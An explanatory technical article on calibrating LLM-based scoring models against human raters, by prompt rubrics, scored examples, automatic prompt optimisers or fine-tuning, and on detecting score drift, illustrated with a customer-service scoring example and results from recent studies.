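# Calibrating a deployed language model's scores by prompt or by fine-tuning, and monitoring them for drift

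## What it means to calibrate a scoring model, and what can drift

A scoring model is a large language model that gives scores, grades or pass/fail verdicts to text such as student essays, chatbot answers, search results and call transcripts. Many research papers call it an LLM judge. Organisations use scoring models mostly because they have more text than people to read it. Netflix uses one to check the one-line messages that tell viewers why the app recommends a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, put the volume at hundreds of thousands of distinct messages a week.

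The operator is the organisation that deploys the scoring model and acts on its scores. The provider is the company that hosts the underlying model and can change or retire it. Calibration means adjusting a scoring model so that its scores match those the intended human raters would give. Drift is a change over time in the scores, or in their agreement with those raters.

### One reply, from prompt to action

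Suppose a company uses a hosted model to score each of its customer-service replies from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and sends every reply that scores below a threshold of 3 to a person. A customer complains that a refund has not arrived after two weeks. The reply quotes the refund policy correctly but doesn't say where the money is. The company's software puts the exchange in a scoring prompt with instructions, a rubric (the written description of what each score means) and perhaps a few scored examples. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and returns "3". Nobody looks at the reply because its score is not below the threshold, although the company's own reviewers would have given it a 2.

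The company could rewrite the scoring prompt, for instance by adding to the rubric that a reply gets at most 2 if it doesn't answer the question. It could change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, by fine-tuning, which is further training on replies with known human scores. Or it could leave the prompt and weights alone and correct the finished score with a score mapping, a formula fitted to human-scored replies. If the model scores 0.8 of a point too high on average, the mapping might subtract 0.8, which would lower the refund reply's score to 2.2 and send it to a person. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses a light mapping learned from a small set of human-scored items. Raising the threshold to 4 would also send the reply to a person, but it wouldn't correct the score.

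Intercom's *CX Scores* describes a real product close to this example, a system that rates customer conversations. The help pages for Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, give the scale as 1 to 5. Intercom asked experienced support staff to review thousands of real conversations, with two reviewers per conversation where possible, and tested the system's scores against their verdicts at every revision.

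The errors calibration must correct are rarely the same across criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 retail and telecom conversations. Both models rated user experience about twice as high as humans did. On the telecom conversations, humans scored safety around irreversible actions four to six times as high as the models did. Subtracting one constant from every score would therefore make the scores on some criteria less accurate.

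Some scoring errors occur because the model was not given relevant information. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, a model rated a question about a payment function as mildly negative, while human annotators with more operational experience rated it as neutral. The researchers attributed the error to the missing interaction history. The direct remedy is to include that history with the item being scored.

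### The other meaning of calibration

In statistics and machine learning, calibration usually concerns stated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Researchers apply the same test to scoring models. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares a model's stated probability that answer A would beat answer B with how often A won. When the model put the chance at 80% or more, its stated probability averaged 88%, and A won 76% of the time. Probabilities taken from the model's log probabilities (the logarithms of the chances it assigns to possible next tokens) were less accurate, averaging 98% when A won 61% of the time. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) ran similar tests on 14 models. Its measures included the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

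*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) treats agreement with human ratings and calibrated probabilities as separate goals, and a model can do well on one but badly on the other. A model that matches the reviewers on nine replies in ten but always reports complete certainty is overconfident, despite its good agreement. If a model instead gives every reply a 4 with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its probabilities are calibrated, but its scores are useless for picking out bad replies. From here on, calibration means agreement with human raters unless the text refers to probabilities.

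"Calibration" is also used more loosely. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) rescale each model's scores so that their overall distribution matches that of the human scores. This puts different models on one scale but does little for any single conversation, because it doesn't change how each model ranks the conversations, and the best rank correlation with human ratings in their tests of conversations between strangers was only 0.32.

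### How to measure agreement

Mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between the model's score and the human one. If reviewers give four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the model gives them 3, 3, 5 and 3, the distances are 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the mean absolute error is 1.0. The measure is easy to read, but it treats a one-point error the same anywhere on the scale. For the company, confusing a 2 with a 3 changes whether a person reads the reply, but confusing a 4 with a 5 has no effect.

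Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose a reviewer and the model each flag 10 of 100 replies, and 5 of the replies they flag are the same. They agree on 90 replies, but would be expected to agree on 82 if they flagged at random at those rates, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. A weighted version counts large gaps on a 1–5 scale more heavily than small ones.

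Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters and allows missing ratings. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same scores were paired at random. If disagreement is measured by squared differences, two reviewers who give four replies the pairs 1–2, 5–5, 2–1 and 5–5 have an alpha of 0.93. The pairs 4–5, 5–5, 5–4 and 5–5 have the same gaps, but their alpha is −0.17 because scores this close together would differ little even if paired at random.

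This matters in customer service, where most scores are high. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had three people and a Gemini model rate 209 sessions from a Salesforce customer-support voice agent. The people's scores for accent handling averaged 4.88 and were within a point of one another in 88.5% of sessions, yet their alpha was 0.04. The Salesforce team attributes its low alphas to scores clustering near the top of the scale. That explanation is less convincing for speech clarity, where alpha was −0.15 partly because the raters did disagree. Their scores were within a point of one another in only 50.7% of sessions, and one rater averaged 3.74 while another averaged 4.85.

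AUC is the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad item ranks worse than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two bad replies both score 2 and three good ones score 1, 3 and 4, four of the six bad–good pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 0.67.

If all five scores rise by a point, AUC is still 0.67, but both bad replies now score 3 and escape review. Correlation is also unaffected by a uniform shift in scores. When Sayyad and colleagues swapped in Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranked sessions about as well as the earlier model but rated audio clarity 1.52 points below the human average. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation as a first step, followed by kappa. Yan, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, is sceptical of correlations because they don't directly measure what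 share of bad responses the model catches. Netflix tracks that share separately and gives it three times the weight of its other measures when tuning its scoring model, since a bad message that gets through reaches viewers.

### Why the raters set the standard

These numbers mean little until they are compared with how well people agree on the same task. A kappa of 0.55 would be a failure where trained people reach 0.8 with each other, but about the best one could ask where they reach 0.55. *Judge's Verdict*, which scores the accuracy of answers, uses a human–human kappa of 0.801 as its baseline. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management reached only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of training to align them, and the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.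 *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that human judges of chatbot answers agreed 82.7% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.478, so they would not meet a required alpha of 0.8 either.

Researchers commonly score a model against the median of a human panel but score the humans against one another. This favors the model, because the median smooths away individual quirks and is easier to match. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* by comparing each rater with the median of the rest. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the best of the original studies' scoring models all fell below this matched human baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent gain. The gap can be wide in conversations too. When Züfle and colleagues had people pick the better of two service calls by task success,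 a held-out rater matched the others 84.2% of the time. The best model reached 64.7%, slightly less than a rule that always picks the shorter call.

Agreement among human reviewers is still only a yardstick for whether a model is interchangeable with one of them. When the reviewers barely agree, matching them is a very low standard, and the fault is more likely to be in the rubric. Sayyad and colleagues recommend rewriting two of their eight rubrics for that reason. Human consensus is also not always ground truth, and *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) starts from cases where it isn't. The labels its five models gave to messages overlapped with one another about as much as the human coders' labels did, but much less with the humans' labels. This suggests a shared, different reading of the material more than random error. The problem is smaller for the company in the example than for a researcher,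 because the company's reviewers apply its own policy. A model that applies a different standard for a good reply is miscalibrated for the company's purposes, even if that standard is defensible.

### Four sources of drift

Suppose the company calibrates its scoring model in January, and by June the share of replies scored below 3 has halved. The replies may have improved, in which case the scores have changed but the calibration still holds. Otherwise, the model's scores no longer match the reviewers' scores as they did in January.

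The provider may have put a new version of the scoring model behind the same name, or changed the software or hardware that runs it. As *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes, a team that sees scores fall cannot tell whether the product got worse or the scoring model changed.

The items may have changed while the model stayed the same. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) define judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard when the cases change. They scored e-commerce chats from 1 to 5 and abruptly changed the mix of good and bad ones. For one automatically tuned prompt, the median error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points before any further edit. That was 12% worse than the untuned prompt did on the same chats. A company runs the same risk when it launches a new product line and gets new kinds of complaints.

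The human standard can also change. In weekly reviews, Netflix found faults that its agreement figures didn't show, such as comparisons between stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. When such a pattern recurs, its writing experts revise the guidelines for the raters and the scoring model together. Human scores from before a revision then reflect an outdated standard.

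The last source of drift is the operator's own edits, such as tightening a sentence in the scoring prompt, dropping an example, or shortening the conversation history to save money. Li tested a stricter scoring prompt and found that it could set off a false alarm about the product being scored.

An operator can only partly distinguish these cases with a reference set, a fixed collection of human-scored items that the model rescores at intervals. Li argues that because the items and labels are fixed, only a change in the scoring model can change the result. Li counts the prompt as part of the scoring model, so the operator can detect a provider's update or its own edit to the prompt, but needs a log of its own changes to tell which occurred. To detect new kinds of items or a change in the human standard, the operator needs new human scores.

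### The provider's secrets and the operator's

The provider of a hosted model usually keeps the weights secret and may change the model or its serving system without telling customers, which is called a silent update. This secrecy also limits the available remedies. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* points out that fine-tuning is often impractical or impossible for someone who reaches the model only through a provider's interface.

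The operator also keeps its own calibration secret from its customers, auditors and the people whose work it scores. This proprietary calibration consists of the scoring prompt, examples, thresholds and score mapping, which may be valuable, or easy to game once public. Kong and colleagues withhold Netflix's main criteria and the identity of its models. Intercom attaches reasons and excerpts to each score, which let a customer check one verdict but would not reveal a recent edit to the prompt.

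A scoring system's prompt can be public while its model is closed, or secret while its model is open. Sayyad and colleagues published their full prompts, but the Gemini models they used run on Google's servers. Kleinkop and colleagues ran one of their two scoring models, an open-weight version of Gemma 4, on a local server, where no provider could replace it unnoticed. An operator with a similar setup could still keep its prompt and thresholds secret, and its customers would then know no more about why their scores suddenly changed than if the model were closed.

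## The case for calibrating by prompt

An operator controls the scoring prompt even without access to the model's weights. This is partly why Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) chose to calibrate the prompt in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*. They add that scoring criteria stay in ordinary language, so people can read them and adjust them when preferences change or an unusual case turns up. An operator can't read criteria in fine-tuned weights or in a soft prompt, which is a short series of trained number vectors placed before the text.

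Calibrating by prompt also needs few human scores. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used only 30 human-scored answers. It gave 20 to a program that turns labelled answers into examples for the scoring prompt, and checked the result on the other 10. Alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. That improvement amounted to five one-step disagreements instead of seven, and ten answers can't settle much.

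A prompt edit takes effect with the next item scored, and testing it takes hours at most. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, compared six versions of their rubrics on five models. They collected about 130,000 responses in just under 24 hours, and the evaluation calls cost $237. A company that wants to rescore a few hundred replies has a far smaller job. If the edit doesn't work, the company can restore the old prompt.

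### A description for every score

Suppose the scoring prompt in the customer-service example contains the line "Rate how helpful the reply is, from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful)." The refund reply is accurate, so a 3 is a fair reading of that line. The company's reviewers gave it a 2 because they had something more definite in mind, which the company could write down:

- 5: answers the customer's question and says what will happen next, and when
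- 4: answers the question but leaves out the next step or its date
- 3: can't answer yet, but asks for the detail needed to do so, such as an order number
- 2: gives correct general information, such as the refund policy, without addressing this customer's case
- 1: gives wrong information or ignores the question

The refund reply now fits the description of a 2 and goes to a person. Replies that do answer the question keep their scores.

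Written criteria tend to improve agreement. Liu and colleagues selected criteria using expert scores, then tested GPT-4 with and without those criteria in its prompt. With the criteria, its average rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.58 to 0.64 on one collection of machine-written summaries and from 0.49 to 0.53 on another. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which covers the grading of AI agents' use of software tools, replacing a structured rubric with a single sentence lowered one model's agreement with the reference grades by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points.

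The description of each score level should refer to things a reader can see in the text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the scoring models came closest to human raters when the descriptions did this. The models were further from the raters when a level seemed to depend on knowledge from outside the text, such as how a typical learner's essay reads. An operator can put some of that knowledge into the prompt, though some of it may be hard to write down.

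Some operators break the scale into yes/no questions, such as whether a generated website shows the right business hours, an example from Pathak's *Calibrating Scores of LLM-as-a-Judge* on GoDaddy's engineering blog. Engineers can see from a failed item what to fix. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), moving from three grades to two raised agreement between models and human annotators by about 20 points. Part of that gain comes from having fewer grades, because raters agree by luck more often with two than with three.

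The checklist answers then have to be combined into one score. A fixed formula keeps every point traceable to an item. Pathak reports better accuracy when the model works through the checklist and then gives an overall score itself, but that score is less traceable.

Making a rubric clearer doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Han and Kim found the clauses on which their five models disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human scores. On news summaries, the models' agreement with one another clearly improved (Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069), but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses instead left agreement with humans slightly higher on all three datasets, though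 that difference could be chance. An operator therefore needs at least some human scores to tell whether a rewrite has helped.

### Scored examples, fixed or retrieved

Han and Kim also cite earlier work on essay scoring and instruction following in which representative examples tended to help, while more complex rubrics hurt. An example shows the model what kind of reply earns a given score. The company might put the refund reply in its prompt, with the score of 2 and the reviewers' reason for it, next to a reply that earned a 4.

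The choice and order of the examples can also bias scores. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) documented this with GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave a small version of the model four labelled film reviews and asked it to label others as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the four examples moved accuracy from 54%, close to guessing, to 93%. The model favoured labels that were common among the examples or came last. When three of the four were positive but the last was negative, it called nearly 90% of reviews negative.

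"Calibrate Before Use" replaced the review with "N/A" to see which label GPT-3 favored. In one prompt, the model gave the positive label a 61.8% probability, when an empty input should give 50%. Dividing each later probability by the matching one for "N/A" corrects this bias, so a review then needs more than 61.8% to count as positive. This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. GPT-3 was far weaker than the models operators use now, and swings of that size may be rarer today. Spreading the examples over the whole scale and trying more than one order still takes little effort.

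A fixed set of examples can't resemble every item. The alternative is to keep a bank of human-scored items and retrieve the closest ones each time, so that the prompt for scoring a refund complaint includes earlier refund complaints. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, scored 90,000 chatbot replies this way with a bank of only 36 items, one for each combination of three chatbot personas, four subject areas and three stages of the conversation. For each new reply, the system retrieved three items by matching on those features, though at most one could match on all of them. The prompt included all five human raters' scores and reasons for each retrieved item, even where the raters disagreed.

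On a held-out set, the model's scores for harm, negative emotion, inappropriate behaviour and empathic language correlated with the human averages at 0.88 to 0.97, with an average error of 0.4 to 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. For how human-like a reply seemed, the correlation was 0.54 and the error 2 points, but the raters also agreed much less with each other on that scale (alpha 0.59). These figures describe the whole set-up, so they don't show how much retrieval added over three fixed examples. The 36 items required 1,620 ratings, each with a written reason, because five people rated every item on nine scales.

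### Criteria and averaging on RewardBench 2

A scoring model often gives the same item different scores on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces this noise and also produces scores between the whole numbers. Suppose the company sends replies that score below 3 to a person, and the model gives a borderline reply a 3 on 60% of runs and a 2 on the other 40%. With one run, the reply has a 40% chance of going to a person. With the average of eight, the chance is about 98%, because a single 2 brings the average below 3. The company would have to reconsider its threshold when it starts averaging, or its reviewers may get many more replies than before. Averaging also doesn't correct an error that every run shares, so if the model scores a reply 0.8 of a point too high on average, the mean of eight runs will still be about 0.8 too high.

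The idea goes back at least to G-Eval, a 2023 method in which a model first writes evaluation steps from the criteria. Liu and colleagues compared their own method with a version of G-Eval that averaged 20 scores per item. That version correlated better with experts than a single GPT-4 score did on one rank correlation measure, and worse on another.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging alongside two changes to the prompt. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four answers per question, one of them correct. The model scores each answer from 1 to 10 and passes if the correct one gets the highest score, with ties counted as failures.

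One change was a one-sentence, task-specific criterion added to a generic list of qualities such as helpfulness and depth. For mathematics, Lail and Markham told the model to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. They finalized these sentences before collecting any data. The other change was a scored example.

| Set-up | Model | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
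| One score | GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score, with criterion | GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight | GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Average of eight, with scored example | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Average of eight, with criterion | GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Average of eight | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8% | 1.3 |
| Average of eight, with criterion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Combining criteria with averaging reached up to 85.8%, which Lail and Markham report as 13.5 points above the baseline. However, the 85.8% is for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the figure 13.5 points lower is for a single score from Claude Sonnet 4.6. When GPT-5.4 was used for both, the gain was 11.9 points. Most of it came from averaging, and averaging three scores gave about 70% of the benefit of averaging eight. Adding a criterion to single scores raised the result by 12 points in mathematics, but there was no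 clear gain on questions with strict formatting rules.

An operator that compares each score with a threshold should expect less from averaging than these numbers suggest. GPT-5.4's single scores tied on 20.4% of questions, and averaging cut that to 4.5%. Since every tie counted as a failure, breaking ties could account for much of the improvement. The test also checks only which answer scores highest, so it would not detect a uniform shift in the scores.

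The scored example added one or two points when the model scored once and nothing detectable when its scores were averaged, and it raised the cost of each question. This is weaker evidence against examples than it seems, because the example's score came from GPT-5.4 itself. It could steady the model's use of the scale but couldn't convey any human's standard. An example from an unrelated category worked about as well as one from the same category, which fits that explanation. An operator would use human-scored examples, which carry information that these lacked.

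### How automatic prompt optimisers work

An optimiser automates the editing by proposing new prompts, testing them on human-scored items and keeping those that produce scores closer to people's. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 draft criteria from many different samples of expert-scored texts, then kept the drafts whose scores correlated best with the experts'. Next they showed GPT-4 cases where its scores differed widely from the experts' and asked it to revise the criteria. They chose the final criteria from the best-performing drafts and revisions.

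A widely used successor is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed for any system that runs on prompts. In the customer-service example it would work like this:

1. The company divides its human-scored replies into a feedback set and a selection set. The pool of candidates starts with the current prompt alone.
2. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and has the scoring model use it on a small batch from the feedback set.
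3. A second language model reads the prompt, the replies, the scoring model's reasoning and the human scores. If the reviewers wrote down reasons, such as "doesn't say where the money is", it reads those too. It then rewrites the prompt.
4. The scoring model tries the new prompt on the same batch. If the scores are no closer to the human ones, GEPA discards it. If they are closer, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA tests it on the whole selection set.
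5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

To choose a prompt to rewrite, GEPA first records which prompts scored highest on each item in the selection set. It then drops any prompt that another equals or beats on every item, and draws from the rest, favouring those that lead on more items. A prompt that is mediocre overall but unusually good on delivery complaints therefore stays in the pool, and later versions can build on it. On four tasks with a small open model, this method raised the average result by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the optimiser always rewrote the current best prompt.

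GEPA is attractive because it improves results with relatively few attempts. It raised a model's average score across six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9, using about 3,900 attempts per task. Reinforcement learning, which changed the same model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000. The tasks included mathematics and question answering, but none was a scoring task.

Kleinkop and colleagues ran GEPA on a scoring prompt for e-commerce chats and compared it with simpler methods. Their rubric synthesis changes only the rubric. A stronger model reads the current rubric and a limited number of human-scored chats, then writes twelve candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions. The scoring model tries all twelve, plus the unchanged prompt, on the same batch, and the method keeps the best of the thirteen, which may be the unchanged prompt.

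Example selection keeps the instructions fixed and searches for the best set of scored examples to include in the prompt. One method adds, removes or swaps one example at a time. It sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on. Another method builds a statistical model of how well earlier sets did and uses it to choose which set to try next.

With at most 163 human-scored messages, rubric synthesis and GEPA each roughly halved the untuned prompt's error when GPT-5.4-nano did the scoring, while example selection cut it by about a tenth. With Gemma 4, a larger search over examples cut the error by 40%. Only rubric synthesis gave one of the best trade-offs between error and compute with both models. These results come from a few runs on one dataset with immediate, reliable human scores. A prompt tuned this way may need retuning when the incoming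 items change or another model takes over.

An optimiser can also make a prompt worse. *SPLICE* (2026) tuned a rubric with a description for each score to match human ratings of chatbot answers. Sampling several rewrites and keeping the best one gave a lower correlation with the raters than the original hand-written rubric did. The prompt produced by the paper's own search method contains explicit "default high" wording, presumably because the raters were generous. Because people can read the prompt, a company that found such a line in its own could ask whether its reviewers were right to be so lenient, and delete the line if they weren't.

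### Sensitivity to wording

Critics object that a model's scores depend on phrasing that should make no difference. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this for 25 scoring models on 880 items. Each item came with two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" A model may give different answers even to an identical prompt, so they ran each version twice and counted only the disagreement beyond that noise. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the loss was about three times as large for rating summaries from 1 to 5 as for the next most sensitive task. This is a concern for the company because its model gives the same kind of score.

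Smaller tests also found that changing a prompt's wording can change a model's judgments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models compared answers to ten questions, repeating each comparison 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 model-question pairs. In *AgentJudgeBench*, small edits such as removing an instruction to start from full marks changed agreement by 1 to 5 percentage points, while adjusting the setting that controls randomness changed it by at most 0.6 points.

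Defenders of prompts can reply that an operator uses one wording, checks it against human scores and then leaves it alone, so equivalent phrasings that it never sends can't affect its scores. The risk arises when somebody edits the prompt, and the operator can rerun its reference set at that point. This reply is largely right, but it means that an agreement figure applies only to the exact prompt that was tested. Strictly speaking, even correcting the prompt's grammar creates a new, untested scoring model.

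There is also evidence that changing the prompt sometimes has little effect. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) rescored solutions to mathematics problems with two other prompt templates, and the rankings correlated above 0.9 throughout. The templates did change the scale of the scores, however, which matters to any operator who uses a threshold. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), scores for forecasters' written reasoning were stable under superficial edits but less stable when the output format changed. When GPT-4o returned its scores without the names of the things it was scoring, 82% of the scores stayed the same.

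### Fixes that break other cases

A prompt change meant to improve results can make them worse too. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added a set of general rules to the prompts of two small open models. With Qwen 2.5, the rules raised passes on a data-extraction task from 4 in 30 to 22, but cut them from 26 in 30 to 9 on a task that required answers with citations from supplied documents. Even guidance that Commey wrote to avoid conflict with the task lowered the other model's passes on the citation task from 19 to 16. These weren't scoring tasks, and larger models may cope better, but a scoring prompt can fail in the same way.

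Suppose the company had corrected the refund reply's score with a single rule that a reply gets at most 2 if it doesn't answer the question. The refund reply would drop to a 2, as intended, but so would every reply that sensibly asks for an order number before looking into a problem, and all of them would go to a person. The longer rubric avoids this by including a separate line for such replies, though its writer has to anticipate them.

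Commey recommends keeping 50 to 200 test cases, few enough to rerun after every change, and comparing the results before the new prompt goes live. For a scoring prompt, the cases would be human-scored items, including kinds the model already handles well. This catches large failures, like the drop from 26 to 9, more reliably than rare ones. If 100 randomly chosen replies show no new errors, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A company that scores 10,000 replies a week might then be making 300 new errors a week without knowing it.

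## The case for training the scorer, and whether it beats a good prompt

A rubric can only include standards that someone has put into words. The company's reviewers might all mark down a reply that apologises three times before it mentions the refund, yet struggle to say how much apology is too much. Advocates of training argue that the reviewers can score a few thousand replies instead of defining the limit, and training will adjust the model until its scores resemble theirs.

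Advocates also point to control, since a company that runs a model on its own machines decides when the weights change, and a customer of a hosted model doesn't. This is a good reason to hold the weights, but it doesn't require training them. Kleinkop and colleagues ran Gemma 4 locally and changed only its prompt. A company that pays a provider to fine-tune and host a model has trained it without gaining this control. The case for training therefore depends mostly on accuracy.

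### How much written criteria leave out

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure the part of human judgement that written criteria miss. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, law, journalism and fiction. Each came with a record of how people had judged it, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a story.

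For each of 42 tasks, they built two predictors of those judgements. One used only a text's scores on a list of criteria, some checked by programs and others by a language model. The other was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on both the texts and their criterion scores. If the criteria captured everything that readers' judgements have in common, adding the text would not make the predictions more accurate.

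Fine-tuning added something beyond the criteria on nearly every task. For votes on short stories, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the fine-tuned model 0.792. Part of that lead came from cues unrelated to quality, such as traces of when the story was posted. Correcting for these lowered the fine-tuned model's AUC towards 0.73, which roughly halves the gap. In peer review, when the two predictors picked different papers as the most likely to be accepted, the fine-tuned model's pick was right about twice as often as the criteria's.

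Spangher and colleagues checked whether the criteria were good enough. They drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written, ran four automatic methods for finding more, and estimated what further searching would add. If the last round raised the AUC by G, and a share μ of its proposals were new, they estimated that all the criteria still unfound would add Gμ/(1 − μ). This is the sum of a series in which each further round adds μ times as much as the one before. With a last gain of 0.004 and 20% new proposals, for example, further searching would add 0.001. The estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first. On the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668.

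No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, though, and an expert might have written better ones. Spangher and colleagues also say only that the other explanations they tested don't account for the remainder, and they avoid calling it tacit knowledge.

The customer-service company probably has a smaller gap than the story forum. Gaps tended to grow with the number of people involved in a judgement. They were largest for crowd votes and smallest where experts picked the best items from a pool. Experts' best-of lists of stories showed no gap. A handful of reviewers who apply a written refund policy are more like those experts than a crowd. Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap where possible, and expect prompts and rubrics to be enough where it is small.

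A prompt can hold scored examples as well as criteria, and those examples can convey a standard that nobody has stated. A gap therefore doesn't by itself show that an operator has to train the scorer.

### What training changes

In supervised fine-tuning, each training item pairs a text with the score that people gave it. The model reads the scoring prompt and the text, then computes a probability for each possible score. A formula called the loss measures how far off it was:

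loss = −log p(human score | prompt and text)

If the model assigns a 25% probability to the refund reply's correct score of 2, the loss is 1.39. At 70%, the loss is 0.36. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on one batch of replies, and the next step uses another batch. The loss usually covers only the score, not the text before it, because the aim is to teach the model to score replies rather than write them.

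This loss ignores the order of the scores. A model that puts 40% on the correct 2 and 60% on a 3 has a loss of 0.92, and so does one that puts the 60% on a 5. The ranked probability score takes the order into account. For each point on the scale, it compares the model's probability of a score at or below that point with 1 if the human score is at or below it and 0 if not, then adds up the squared differences. The first model then has a loss of 0.36 and the second 1.08. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) trained with both losses on ordered scales. With the ranked version, the model's spread of scores came closer to the human spread in 39 of 42 comparisons.

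Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory and leaves the operator with a complete new copy of the model for each task. Most of the studies below use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin B and A are, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The operator can store the correction as a small separate file and remove it to get the original model back.

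A soft prompt leaves all the model's weights unchanged. A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt adds extra vectors in front of these that don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only the numbers in the extra vectors, using the same loss. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, 32 extra vectors contain 131,072 numbers, as many as a rank-16 correction to a single matrix.

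The method that Lyu and colleagues introduced in October 2026 changes neither the weights nor the input. It alters the model's hidden state, the vector that the model has computed partway through its work on an item:

h′ = h + αVa(x)

V holds a small set of directions, a(x) sets how far to move along each one for item x, and α again scales the result. A simple trained formula computes a(x) from the hidden state and the scores the model was about to give. The rest of the model then runs as usual. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this method required training 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for LoRA.

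All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so the operator of a hosted model can only use whatever form of training the provider sells.

### Small trained models against large prompted ones

The most favourable recent result for training comes from customer service. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used e-commerce chats in which three people had scored each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The researchers trained a soft prompt of 32 vectors for each criterion on 9,615 replies and tested it on another 1,941. With soft prompts, the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the human scores better than two hosted models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three criteria. Llama 3.1 8B clearly beat both hosted models on personalisation, but the much smaller Llama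 3.2 1B did worse than both.

However, Janusko and colleagues gave the hosted models only a short rubric with one description per score, while the human annotators had worked from a longer guideline. When Qwen received that guideline in its prompt, its agreement with humans on toxicity rose from an alpha of −0.398 to 0.757 without any training.

The wording of the short rubric may explain much of this jump. It asks for a toxicity score from 1 to 5, but reserves 5 for replies with no toxicity at all. The guideline explicitly defines 1 as worst and 5 as best. Llama 3.1 8B applied the short rubric's scale partly backwards, and reversing its scores raised alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. The GPT models may well have applied it correctly. But they were tested without the guideline, scored examples or a tuned prompt, so the study doesn't show whether training beats a good prompt on a hosted model. Neither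 was OpenAI's strongest model.

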